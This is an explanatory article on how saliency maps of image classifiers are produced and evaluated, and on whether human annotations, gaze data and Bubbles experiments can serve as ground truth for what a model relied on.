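# Human judgement as ground truth for saliency maps of vision models

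## What is a saliency map, and what would make one correct?

A saliency map is a grid of scores, the size of an image, meant to show how much each part of the image mattered to a vision model's output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. People who build or audit vision models use these maps to look for faults. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training photographs showed mostly male doctors and almost only female nurses. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

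A map is useful in this way only if it is right about the model, so researchers want to score maps as right or wrong. Many do this by comparing the map with regions that people marked as important. Whether this comparison can tell if a map is right depends on what "right" means and how the maps are produced.

### A classifier and a picture of a cow

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each category on a fixed list. The number for a category *c* is its class score, written $S_c(I)$ for an image $I$. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights, often many millions of them, until the correct category tends to score highest. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Methods for making saliency maps often start from the raw score instead, because the probability of "cow" can rise when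 only the score for "horse" has fallen.

A photograph shows a brown cow standing side-on in a green field, with a yellow tag in its ear. The classifier gives "cow" the highest score. Which parts of the photograph produced that score?

### Three ways to make the map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with an easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network computes nothing so simple. But for images very close to the cow photograph $I_0$, a weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

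$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, yields all of these derivatives at once. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for its red, green and blue values, and the map keeps the largest in absolute size. If a pixel has a high value on the map, a tiny change to it would change the cow score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object and entered their maps in a contest for locating objects, so the idea that a good map should highlight the cow is as old as the method. In practice, gradient maps are speckled. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) finds it implausible that the dark pixels between two bright ones have no importance, since they probably belong to the same shape.

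Grad-CAM gives up fine detail. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers, each holding a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to some visual pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or a dog's face in the later ones. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last convolutional layer and compute how strongly the class score $y^c$ depends on each feature map $A^k$, averaging the derivative over all $Z$ cells of the grid:

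$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then add the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. In the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. On the cow it might be a soft blob over the head and shoulders that spills into the grass, too coarse to separate the ear from its tag. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the averaging step treats a feature map as equally relevant everywhere in the image,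 which is hard to defend when the object is small. Bau sees no justification for the averaging rule beyond its working well in practice.

The third method, which needs no calculus, is to cover part of the image and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image to test whether a classifier responds to the object or only to its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The map records the drop in probability at each position of the square. In a lecture example from Krishna and Kamath (2026), in *Interpretability*, a patch over part of an elephant lowers the probability of "elephant" from 0.95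 to 0.75, so that position scores 0.20.

Ablation replaces part of an image to see how much the model's output changes. It is slow because one map takes hundreds of runs of the network. Bau notes that the choice of mask is also arbitrary, because a blur or a circle would do as well as a grey square. Krishna and Kamath add that a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the training images, so the change in output may be partly due to the square itself.

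### Where people look, and what a model relies on

Vision scientists had been using the term "saliency map" differently, to mean a map of how conspicuous each part of a scene is. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program that uses such a map to predict where attention will go. The program computes 42 feature maps for brightness, colour and orientation, finds the places that differ most from their surroundings, and combines the results into one saliency map. Simulated attention goes to the highest peak, then to the next. In one street scene, it went first to an orange telephone box.

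This program has no classifier and no categories. *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* (Veale, Hafed and Yoshida, 2017) reviews evidence that maps of this sort predict eye movements well, and distinguishes them from "priority maps", which also reflect the viewer's goals. In the cow photograph, the yellow ear tag would probably be a peak on Itti and colleagues' map because yellow stands out against brown, but the tag may not affect a classifier's cow score at all.

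Studies that compare a classifier's map with records of human attention involve both senses of "saliency map". *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes this comparison on 1,000 images from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements as a substitute for gaze. It treats the match as a measure of plausibility and tests separately whether the highlighted pixels drive the model's predictions.

### Faithful or plausible

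That separation follows a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, say plausibility is usually measured by how much the map overlaps with features that people marked.

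Ground truth is the reference answer used to judge whether a saliency map is right. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes two sources for it. Sometimes researchers build the data so that only one reason for the label is available, and comparing the map with that reason tests whether the map is true to the model. More often the reference comes from human annotation, and the comparison tests plausibility.

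Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "cow", but one responds to the animal's head and body and the other to the pasture. A map that highlights the cow will convince nearly everyone, but it is faithful only to the first classifier. A map that highlights the pasture looks like a mistake, even though it is faithful to the second. Swapping the classifiers changes whether a given map is faithful but not how plausible it is, because plausibility depends only on the map, the picture and the people judging. A program that outlined any cow without using the classifier at all would therefore produce highly plausible maps for every classifier.

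The grass classifier is realistic. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial labelling service for three pictures of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "Cow", "Pasture" and "Grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the reverse error, in which a network might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

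These are anecdotes, but Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) measured the effect across 35 models, including recent designs. When they cut objects out and put them on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the object and filled the hole, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. So these classifiers rely mainly on the object and partly on context, meaning the rest of the image. A faithful map of the cow photograph would therefore probably put most of its weight on the cow and some on the grass, but scoring it against an outline of the cow would penalize the weight on the grass.

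Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the complete description of the model, which nobody could read. Any map is a drastic summary, so it leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question and find ways to say when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

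### What the model used, what people use, what people say

Scoring a saliency map against human marks runs together three questions about the cow:

- What did the classifier use to arrive at "cow"?
- What do people use when they recognise the cow?
- What do people say they use?

Each question calls for its own evidence. To learn what people use, an experimenter can hide parts of the photograph and see when viewers stop recognising the animal. To learn what people say they use, the experimenter can ask them to mark the important parts. An annotator who circles the head and horns has answered the last question. The circle is evidence about the classifier only if the annotator's report matches what the annotator's own vision relied on, and that in turn matches what the classifier relied on. Either match can fail. On the second, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* notes that people also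 recognise objects faster in their expected setting, but that missing context hurts their recognition much less than a network's.

Some benchmarks do not ask anyone the last question. According to DFKI's catalogue, many reuse outlines or boxes drawn for other purposes, which record where the cow is but not why anyone called it a cow. The catalogue notes that comparing saliency maps with these references relies on the assumption that a model which predicts accurately must be using the intended evidence. This assumption fails for the grass classifier, which relies on the grass but predicts accurately as long as the cows are in fields.

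Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge whether a map is faithful to the model by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

### Why nobody can look up what the model used

Researchers with full access to a network can read every weight in it and every intermediate number it computes for the cow photograph, but none of those numbers is the amount by which a given pixel mattered. To calculate that amount, they have to define what it means for a pixel to matter, and the answer depends on which definition they choose.

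Suppose a classifier gives a two-pixel image the score $S = 2a + b$, and in one image $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$. The gradient is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so by this measure $a$ matters more. Turning each pixel black (0) in turn lowers the score by 0.2 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$, so by this measure $b$ matters more. Turning each pixel mid-grey (0.5) instead raises the score by 0.8 for $a$ and lowers it by 0.4 for $b$. All of these figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the pixels.

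Real networks add a further complication because parts of an image act in combination. For example, a classifier's cow score might be the larger of two values, its evidence from the cow (5.1) and its evidence from the grass (5.0). The gradient map then lies entirely on the cow. But covering the whole cow lowers the score by only 0.1, because the score then comes from the grass, so an occlusion map is almost blank. One could argue either that this classifier used the grass or that it didn't.

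In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and argue that all of them make assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question. Such conflicts are common. They cite work by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their standard of faithfulness and found that Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with them over 2,510 images. This was higher than the older methods they tried, but still weak agreement for two methods that seem to answer the same question.

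Narrower questions do have exact answers. Anyone with the network can turn a particular patch grey and measure how the cow score changes. The difficulty is combining many such measurements into a single map of what the network relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

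Unless researchers planted the evidence a network uses, they have no known correct map for the cow photograph. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that ground truth exists for where an object is, but not for what a model relied on. Human explanations are easy to collect and compare with a saliency map, and Jin and colleagues observe that they are now commonly used as a substitute.

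## Can people say what they used to recognise an object?

A human annotation can stand in for the missing correct map only if people know what they themselves relied on, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Almost anyone who glances at the photograph of the brown cow will say "cow" at once. If asked which parts of the picture they used, they will probably mention the head, the legs and perhaps the udder. But they did not work through such a list before answering, and the experience of seeing a cow does not reveal whether they relied most on the head, the outline of the body or the field.

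In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, the vision scientists Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) write that people recognise an object by using selected information from its image on the retina, and that this information "is not available to conscious experience". Falchi, a computer scientist, quotes a similar remark by Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, that people have no access to the processes by which they recognise a familiar object or person.

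### Tacit knowledge and introspection

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that "we know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, and he used the term for both recognition and physical skill. He was certain that he could ride a bicycle and pick out his own raincoat from among twenty others, but he could not say clearly how he did either.

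Polanyi worried that people may be unable to explain their judgements. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson suggested that people may instead explain them readily but incorrectly. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) cites their work as evidence that verbal reports on mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Tan gives the example of admissions, where people may use legitimate information about applicants to justify a preference that is really based on race. Similarly, an annotator might mark a cow's horns because horns are a good reason to call something a cow, whether or not the annotator relied on them.

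Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people do sometimes report their reasons correctly, so the useful question is when they do. Anders Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to during a task, but often have to guess when asked afterwards why they did it. Their argument gives little support to reports about object recognition, which is so fast and automatic that there are hardly any intermediate steps to attend to.

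Tan, who writes about explanations of text rather than images, argues that explaining a label takes more understanding than assigning one. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Tan also points out that people give explanations for labels that are wrong, so an annotator's ability to produce an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is accurate.

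Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2026) directly tested the gap between what people look at and what they say they used. They asked 30 volunteers to sort more than 120 images into two groups without telling them the rule. Each image had a coloured, patterned shape on the left and another on the right, and only one side mattered for the sorting. Cameras tracked the volunteers' eyes. The two shapes flickered at different rates, too fast to notice, so the team could tell from brain recordings which shape a volunteer was attending to.

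At first the volunteers guessed and looked everywhere. As their accuracy rose, their gaze and attention moved to the informative side. MIT News' *How some skills become second nature* reports that, when surveyed, they still always said they had focused on each entire image. After the team showed them maps of their own gaze, they improved more than a control group with equal training. The survey asked how they had learned the task, and they had looked at the whole image early on, so some of them may have been describing that phase. The shapes were also artificial and the skill was new. Still, the volunteers were using one half of the picture, and eye tracking showed which half more accurately than their own reports did.

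### Finding out without asking

Vision scientists can get around introspection by hiding parts of the picture. They look for diagnostic regions, meaning parts of an image whose visibility changes whether an observer recognises the object. The best-known method for finding such regions comes from Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*. Applied to the cow photograph and a matching photograph of a horse, it would go like this:

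1. A computer covers one of the photographs with a grey sheet and cuts a number of soft-edged round holes in it, the "bubbles", at random places.
2. A viewer looks at the fragments and answers "cow" or "horse".
3. The computer records where the holes were and whether the answer was right, then draws new holes for the next trial.
4. It adjusts the number of holes to keep the viewer right about 75% of the time. A viewer who is always right, or who is only guessing, gives no information about which holes helped.
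5. After many trials, it works out for each place in the picture how often viewers were right when that place was visible.

The last step is a simple ratio. If $W_t(x)$ is how visible place $x$ was on trial $t$, the score of that place is

$$P(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} W_t(x)}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} W_t(x)}$$

Suppose viewers were right on 75% of all trials. If the muzzle was fully visible on 1,000 trials and viewers were right on 900 of them, the muzzle scores 0.90. If a patch of sky was visible on 1,000 trials and viewers were right on 750 of them, it scores 0.75, the same as the overall success rate, so seeing it made no difference.

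Bonnar and colleagues used the method on faces. They showed 45 students the same ten people, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group of students had to name the person, another had to say whether the face was male or female, and a third had to say whether it was expressive. The computer also split each face into layers, from coarse blur to fine detail, and placed bubbles separately in every layer except the coarsest. Students needed an average of 33 bubbles to name the person, 20 to judge gender and 15 to judge expression.

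The groups all saw the same faces, but the diagnostic regions changed with the question. For identity, the eyes, mouth and chin all mattered. For expression, the mouth mattered but the eyes did not. For gender, the only fine detail that mattered was around the eye on the left of the picture. If the same is true of animals, the parts of a photograph that viewers use to tell a cow from a horse may differ from those they use to tell a cow from a car. An annotator who marks "the important parts" would then have to choose some set of alternatives, probably without noticing.

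Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a program that used whatever parts of the images differed most between categories. The regions it used overlapped only partly with those the students used, so people were not simply using all the information available.

The method doesn't require observers to explain anything, or even to speak. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used it on pigeons that had learned to discriminate faces, and found that the birds relied on some of the same features that people use.

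### What Bubbles costs, and what it may distort

Searching a picture with random holes is inefficient because it takes many trials. Each student in the face experiment did 1,000 trials, and Bonnar and colleagues analysed the last 500, which gave them 7,500 for each of the three questions. Another version of the method varies the fineness of the visible detail instead of its location. *Strategy Shift Toward Lower Spatial Frequencies* reports that studies using this version have typically needed between 10,800 and 34,500 trials per condition.

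Everyday photographs require even more trials, because the object is in a different place in each one and results from one picture do not carry over to the next. For *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) collected about 36,000 trials to map 40 photographs, or 900 per photograph. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 images would take 900,000 trials. Asking a few people to click on the important parts takes a few minutes per image, which largely explains why most benchmark designers ask people instead.

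Murray and Gold (2004) criticise the method in *Troubles with bubbles*, arguing that seeing a few fragments is so unlike seeing a whole picture that people may change their strategy. Suppose the horns, the muzzle and the udder in the cow photograph would each be enough to recognise the cow, but people who see the whole picture use only the muzzle. When the holes in the sheet show only the udder, they will use the udder. Over thousands of trials, the map will highlight all three features, although people ordinarily use only one. The previous section described a similar objection to using grey patches in tests on classifiers, which is that covering part of an image does more than remove information.

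Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem and compared how well people identified whole faces, faces cut down to the diagnostic regions, and faces cut down to the remaining regions. People did about as well with the diagnostic regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the remaining regions. Murray and Gold were unconvinced because the diagnostic fragments had higher contrast than the same regions in the whole faces, which would have made them easier to see. They also argued that people will do well with a picture that shows several interchangeable features, whether or not they normally use them all.

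Murray and Gold demonstrated the danger by having three students judge whether a square was "fat" or "thin". The square had no drawn sides, only a clipped disc at each corner, but people who see the whole figure perceive illusory edges joining the discs. Earlier work had shown that people make this judgement from one or two whole vertical sides, including the stretches where nothing is drawn. Observers' strategies changed drastically when the figure was shown through bubbles, which break up the illusion.

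Murray and Gold also worked out what a Bubbles map measures for a simple mathematical observer. This observer has to tell picture $I_X$ from picture $I_Y$. It multiplies what it sees, place by place, by a template of weights $T$, adds up the results together with some random noise, and answers "X" if the total is high enough. If it has no bias towards either answer, the expected map is

$$E[B] = u + v\,\big(b * b * (T \circ (I_X - I_Y))\big)$$

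Here $\circ$ is pointwise multiplication, $b$ is the shape of one bubble, $*$ is blurring, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. Apart from the blurring, the map differs from its background level only where the two pictures differ and the observer gives weight to that place. So for this kind of observer, Bubbles finds what helps them answer correctly, but not everything that influences their answers. An older technique recovers the template itself by adding random noise to the whole picture and checking which noise patterns go with which answers.

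Gosselin and Schyns accepted this proof but defended their method in a reply, *No troubles with bubbles*. In a rejoinder, Murray and Gold (2004) maintained that the simple relationship does not hold in general for observers that combine information in more complicated ways. Human vision surely combines information in such ways, so a Bubbles map is good evidence of which regions are enough for people to recognise something, but weaker evidence of which regions they use when they can see the whole picture.

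### A guessing game with human and machine clues

If people know which parts of a picture matter, other people should be able to recognise the object quickly from those parts. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 300 photographs from ImageNet, six for each of 50 familiar kinds of object. ImageNet is a large collection that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Software cut each photograph into 50 irregular segments that roughly followed the edges in the picture.

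In the first stage, online workers saw a photograph together with the name of the object. They clicked on all the segments that helped them identify it, starting with the most important. The instructions encouraged them to include segments from the surroundings if those helped. Five workers did this for each photograph, and the researchers merged their rankings into one. The workers agreed well, with an average rank-biased overlap of 0.7. This measure runs from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, and it gives most weight to the top places.

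Zhang and colleagues then produced three competing rankings by applying an attribution method called SHAP to the image classifiers Inception, Inception-ResNet and VGG. SHAP divides credit for a model's output among the segments, using a game theory rule for splitting a team's winnings.

In the second stage, 309 new workers played a guessing game. A photograph started out covered, and its segments appeared one at a time in the order of one of the four rankings. After each new segment, the player could make up to three guesses. The player who needed the fewest segments received a small bonus.

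| Order in which segments appeared | Images recognised within 5 segments | Images recognised in total (of 300) | Average segments needed, easy images | Average segments needed, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | 62 | 222 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Human annotators | 33 | 217 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Inception | 21 | 236 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| VGG | 16 | 244 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

People's choices were good clues, though not the best available. Within five segments, players recognised nearly twice as many images in Inception-ResNet's order as in the order people had chosen. They also recognised fewer images in total with the human order than with any other. But the human order was clearly better than Inception's or VGG's at the start, and on average it was less than one segment behind the best order. In a direct comparison, players recognised 130 images faster with Inception-ResNet's order and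 98 faster with the human order.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the images where Inception-ResNet did much better than the annotators. The annotators had concentrated on the object, while the network's order also included informative parts of the surroundings. For a photograph of women in kimonos, the annotators' top five segments were all kimono. The networks' top five included faces and hands, from which a player can tell that people are wearing the patterned cloth. Favouring the surroundings could also make the clues worse. For a picture of a boathouse, the networks tended to reveal sky, river and grass, and the annotators' segments, mostly the building, were more helpful.

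One explanation, raised by Zhang and colleagues, is that people use context without realising it. Their experiment cannot establish this because the annotators and the players had different tasks. The annotators saw the whole picture and its name, and picked what seemed important. They were not asked to help someone else guess, as people are in games such as ClickMe. Ranking segments by their individual importance does not necessarily make a good sequence of clues. If the five most important segments are all pieces of the same cloud, each may deserve its rank, but the fifth adds little for someone who has already seen the other four.

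The researchers' own comparison of the rankings gives some support to this reading. On easy images, people had also selected 87% of Inception-ResNet's top five segments. Annotators clicked on an average of 17 or 18 segments per image, so they had usually included the useful ones somewhere in their ranking. Much of the difference between the two rankings was in which segments came first.

The totals deserve less weight than the early results because some segments appeared in random order at the end. These were the segments that no annotator had clicked and, for Inception and Inception-ResNet, those to which SHAP had given no importance. For VGG, however, SHAP ranked nearly all 50 segments, so players given VGG's ranking were still getting ordered clues late in the game when others were getting random ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain VGG's total of 244.

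Murray and Gold's objection applies here too. Piecing together an object from isolated segments is a puzzle, and people may solve it with a kind of reasoning they never need when they look at an ordinary photograph. The game measures which segments help people solve that puzzle.

### Is the outline of the object enough?

Many benchmarks use the outline of the object as the reference instead of asking annotators what they used to recognise it. If people recognised cows purely from the cow, an outline would at least be a correct account of what they use. *MAPS* reports human experiments that offer evidence on whether people recognise objects this way.

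Muzellec and colleagues showed people a photograph for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for another tenth. Two pictures then appeared, one showing the same kind of object as the photograph and one showing another kind, and the viewer chose between them. There were ten kinds of object, including dogs, bears, cars and chairs. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers first measured how well people did on the original photographs, then altered 40 of these in two ways. For the object-only images, they traced the object's outline by hand and turned everything outside it grey. For the Bubbles images, they kept the regions found to be most diagnostic in their 36,000 Bubbles trials and greyed out the rest.

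The researchers measured accuracy, the share of correct choices, and what they call consistency. For each of the 40 photographs, they calculated how often people chose correctly when shown the whole photograph and how often when shown the altered version. Consistency is the correlation between these two sets of figures. It is high if the photographs that cause the most errors in their original form also cause the most errors when altered.

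Object-only images gave an accuracy of 0.93 and a consistency of 0.38. Bubbles images gave a lower accuracy (0.83) but a higher consistency (0.56) at the visibility level for which Muzellec and colleagues report both figures.

High accuracy on object-only images shows that people can recognise an object without its background, but not that they ignore the background when it is there. Suppose people make many mistakes on a photograph of a bear in a dark forest and almost none on a bear in snow. If they relied only on the bear in both cases, the first bear should still be harder to recognise after the forest and snow are cut away. If the difference disappears, the surroundings contributed to it. The low consistency of object-only images means that removing the background often changed which images people found difficult. An account of what people use has to explain both why they still succeeded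 without the background and why much of the pattern in their errors was lost.

The low figure of 0.38 is not just noise. Noise was a concern because when nearly everyone is right about nearly every image, there is little variation left to correlate. But Muzellec and colleagues compared one half of the trials with the other for each set of results, and the reliability was above 0.8 every time. Two measurements that reliable could in principle correlate at 0.8 or more, so 0.38 is a real shortfall. The 0.56 for the Bubbles regions also falls short, so they are an incomplete account too.

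The result doesn't show how the surroundings matter. A forest might be evidence for "bear", or it might make the bear hard to pick out, in which case it affects viewers without their relying on it. Either way, an outline of the object leaves out part of what determines whether people recognise it. The study also used only 40 photographs, and viewers had a tenth of a second, too little time to look around. People who can study a picture for longer may rely on its parts differently.

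In a further experiment, Muzellec and colleagues replaced the human-derived regions with regions from the saliency map of ConvNeXt, the classifier whose pattern of errors was closest to people's. They showed only the map's highest-scoring pixels. With the top 5% of pixels visible, people still chose correctly 84% of the time. Across the levels of visibility tested, they were more accurate on these images than on Bubbles images. They were also somewhat more consistent, though this difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). The regions from the model's map therefore helped people recognise objects at least as well as those from tens of thousands of Bubbles trials, and finding them did not require anyone to report what they were looking at.

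### How much do people's marks leave out?

People know a good deal about which parts of a picture identify an object, so the strong claim that they cannot say why they see a cow is false. Strangers who saw only the segments that Zhang and colleagues' annotators had ranked first recognised more objects than strangers who saw the segments that a neural network had ranked first, for two of the three networks.

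The weaker claim, that people leave out some of what they used, has better support. Annotators put too little of the surroundings near the top of their lists, at least for helping others guess the object. The *MAPS* results also imply that the surroundings affect recognition more than an annotator would suggest by circling the object.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong about what they used to recognise an object. Five people who all follow the rule "click on the object" will mark similar places, whatever they actually used to recognise it. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues' volunteers gave a consistent account of where they had looked, but this conflicted with the eye-tracking data. High agreement does show that the next annotator will probably mark the same places, which makes a benchmark repeatable.

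Some judgements may not rest on any particular part of an object. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes experts who inspect grain for disease and damage. They usually judge a grain as a whole, sometimes together with others from the same pile, and for some diseases their reason is simply that the whole grain looks unhealthy. It is unclear what these experts should mark. Outlining the entire grain would honestly reflect their judgement, but a benchmark could not use that outline to distinguish a good saliency map from a poor one.

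Even a complete set of marks would show only where the evidence was. Tan makes this point about highlighted passages of text, which identify the evidence for a label but not how that evidence supports it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that two observers can consider the same region of an image important and still use it differently. An annotator who circles a cow's head may have recognised the animal by its horns, the shape of its muzzle, or the way its head sits low in front of a heavy body.

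## How are human judgements collected and turned into a score?

Instructions to annotators vary a great deal, and what a researcher can learn from an annotation depends on what the annotator was asked to mark. Depending on the instruction, one person might trace the edge of a cow in an image, while another might circle only the parts that helped them recognise it. Benchmarks use both kinds of marks as human annotations.

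### Tracing the object or marking its important parts

The easiest annotations to obtain are those that already exist. PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 everyday kinds of object, comes with hand-drawn outlines that show which pixels belong to each object, such as a cow. A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the cow, is quicker to draw but less exact, because it includes the grass between the cow's legs.

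In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to view 100 ImageNet photographs on a tablet and outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. These requests differ because if a cow can be recognised from either its horns or its udder alone, no single part fits the second description.

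Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) ran a larger version in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, with 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Ten online workers per photograph drew loops around the "salient area(s)" that explain the named object. The researchers overlaid the ten sets of loops, so pixels chosen by more workers have higher values in the combined annotation. In photographs of living things, workers tended to choose the face.

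The researchers also traced each object exactly and deleted everything the workers had marked outside it, to correct for unsteady hands. This also removes any patch of grass that a worker circled on purpose, so a map that puts weight on the pasture will score lower, as it would against a plain outline.

### Uncovering a picture for someone else

Some researchers hide the picture and have people reveal the useful parts. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) built the VQA-HAT dataset this way in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. Online workers were given a blurred photograph and a question, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed the photograph with the mouse to sharpen the regions that helped them answer. The team tried three versions of the task, then showed the partly sharpened pictures to other people and measured how often they answered correctly.

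| What the first worker could see | Correct answers from the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, sharp original, question and answer | 71.2% |
| (Second group sees the whole sharp picture) | 80.0% |

Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. Workers who could see the sharp original had the most information but chose the least helpful regions. Das and colleagues think this version of the task was counterintuitive because workers had to imagine what someone without the original would need. People who draw loops on an ordinary photograph face a similar problem because they already see everything.

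The team adopted the second version and collected annotations for 59,849 question-picture pairs from about 800 workers. They asked workers to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. Many different regions can be sufficient for this. If the cat's head is enough to answer "What animal is this?", so is any larger region that contains the head. Das and colleagues add that looking for the smallest sufficient region doesn't help, because people could probably still answer if some random pixels were blacked out.

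*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) turns the task into an online game for two players, called Clicktionary. The "teacher" sees a photograph and paints over it with the mouse. The "student" sees a blank rectangle that fills in wherever the teacher paints, and types guesses. Once the teacher starts, the painting continues without a break until the student guesses correctly. Each new patch has to touch the last, so the starting point matters. Pairs compete to use the fewest patches. The final annotation for a photograph is the average over all pairs.

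Finding two players at the same moment proved too difficult on a large scale. In ClickMe, the successor game from the same laboratory, an image classifier takes the student's place. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, describe how it works:

1. The player sees a photograph with the name of the object above it.
2. The player paints the parts that are most informative for recognising the object.
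3. The classifier tries to recognise the object from the painted parts alone.
4. The round ends when it succeeds or when seven seconds have passed. The player earns more points for a faster success, and high scorers win prizes.

The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 annotations of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. This is by far the largest collection of its kind, but it averages only about 2.4 annotations per photograph.

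ClickMe annotations correlate strongly with annotations of the same photographs from Clicktionary, where the partner was a person. This suggests that ClickMe players did little to tailor their painting to what the classifier responds to. The team also tested whether the painted parts are useful to people. They briefly showed 120 online workers photographs with most of the picture scrambled, and the workers had about half a second to say whether there was an animal. Workers reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible when these were the pixels ClickMe players had favoured.

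So the painted parts are enough for people to detect an animal. This experiment doesn't show whether people rely on those parts when they can see the whole picture, which is the question Murray and Gold raised about Bubbles. According to *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), ClickMe annotations fall mostly on the object and not its surroundings, and favour its front or face. Players painted even the faces of snakes, which are not prominent, perhaps because people recognise snakes by their faces, or because a face seems like the natural thing to point to.

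### Recording where people look

SALICON, the mouse-movement dataset, contains 20,000 photographs. Participants moved the mouse over a blurred picture to wherever they wanted to look. They had no question to answer or object to find, so their movements show what interested them. To see whether these regions resemble the ones that help with recognition, Linsley and colleagues ran Clicktionary on some of the same photographs. The two sets of annotations had a rank correlation of only 0.14, so a saliency map that matched one closely would usually match the other poorly.

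Some gaze datasets give viewers a task. For MexCulture, a collection of photographs of Mexican buildings, participants had to identify the architectural style while a camera tracked their eyes. *There is More to Attention* uses these recordings, which cover 284 of the collection's 20,000 photographs, alongside SALICON to test plausibility.

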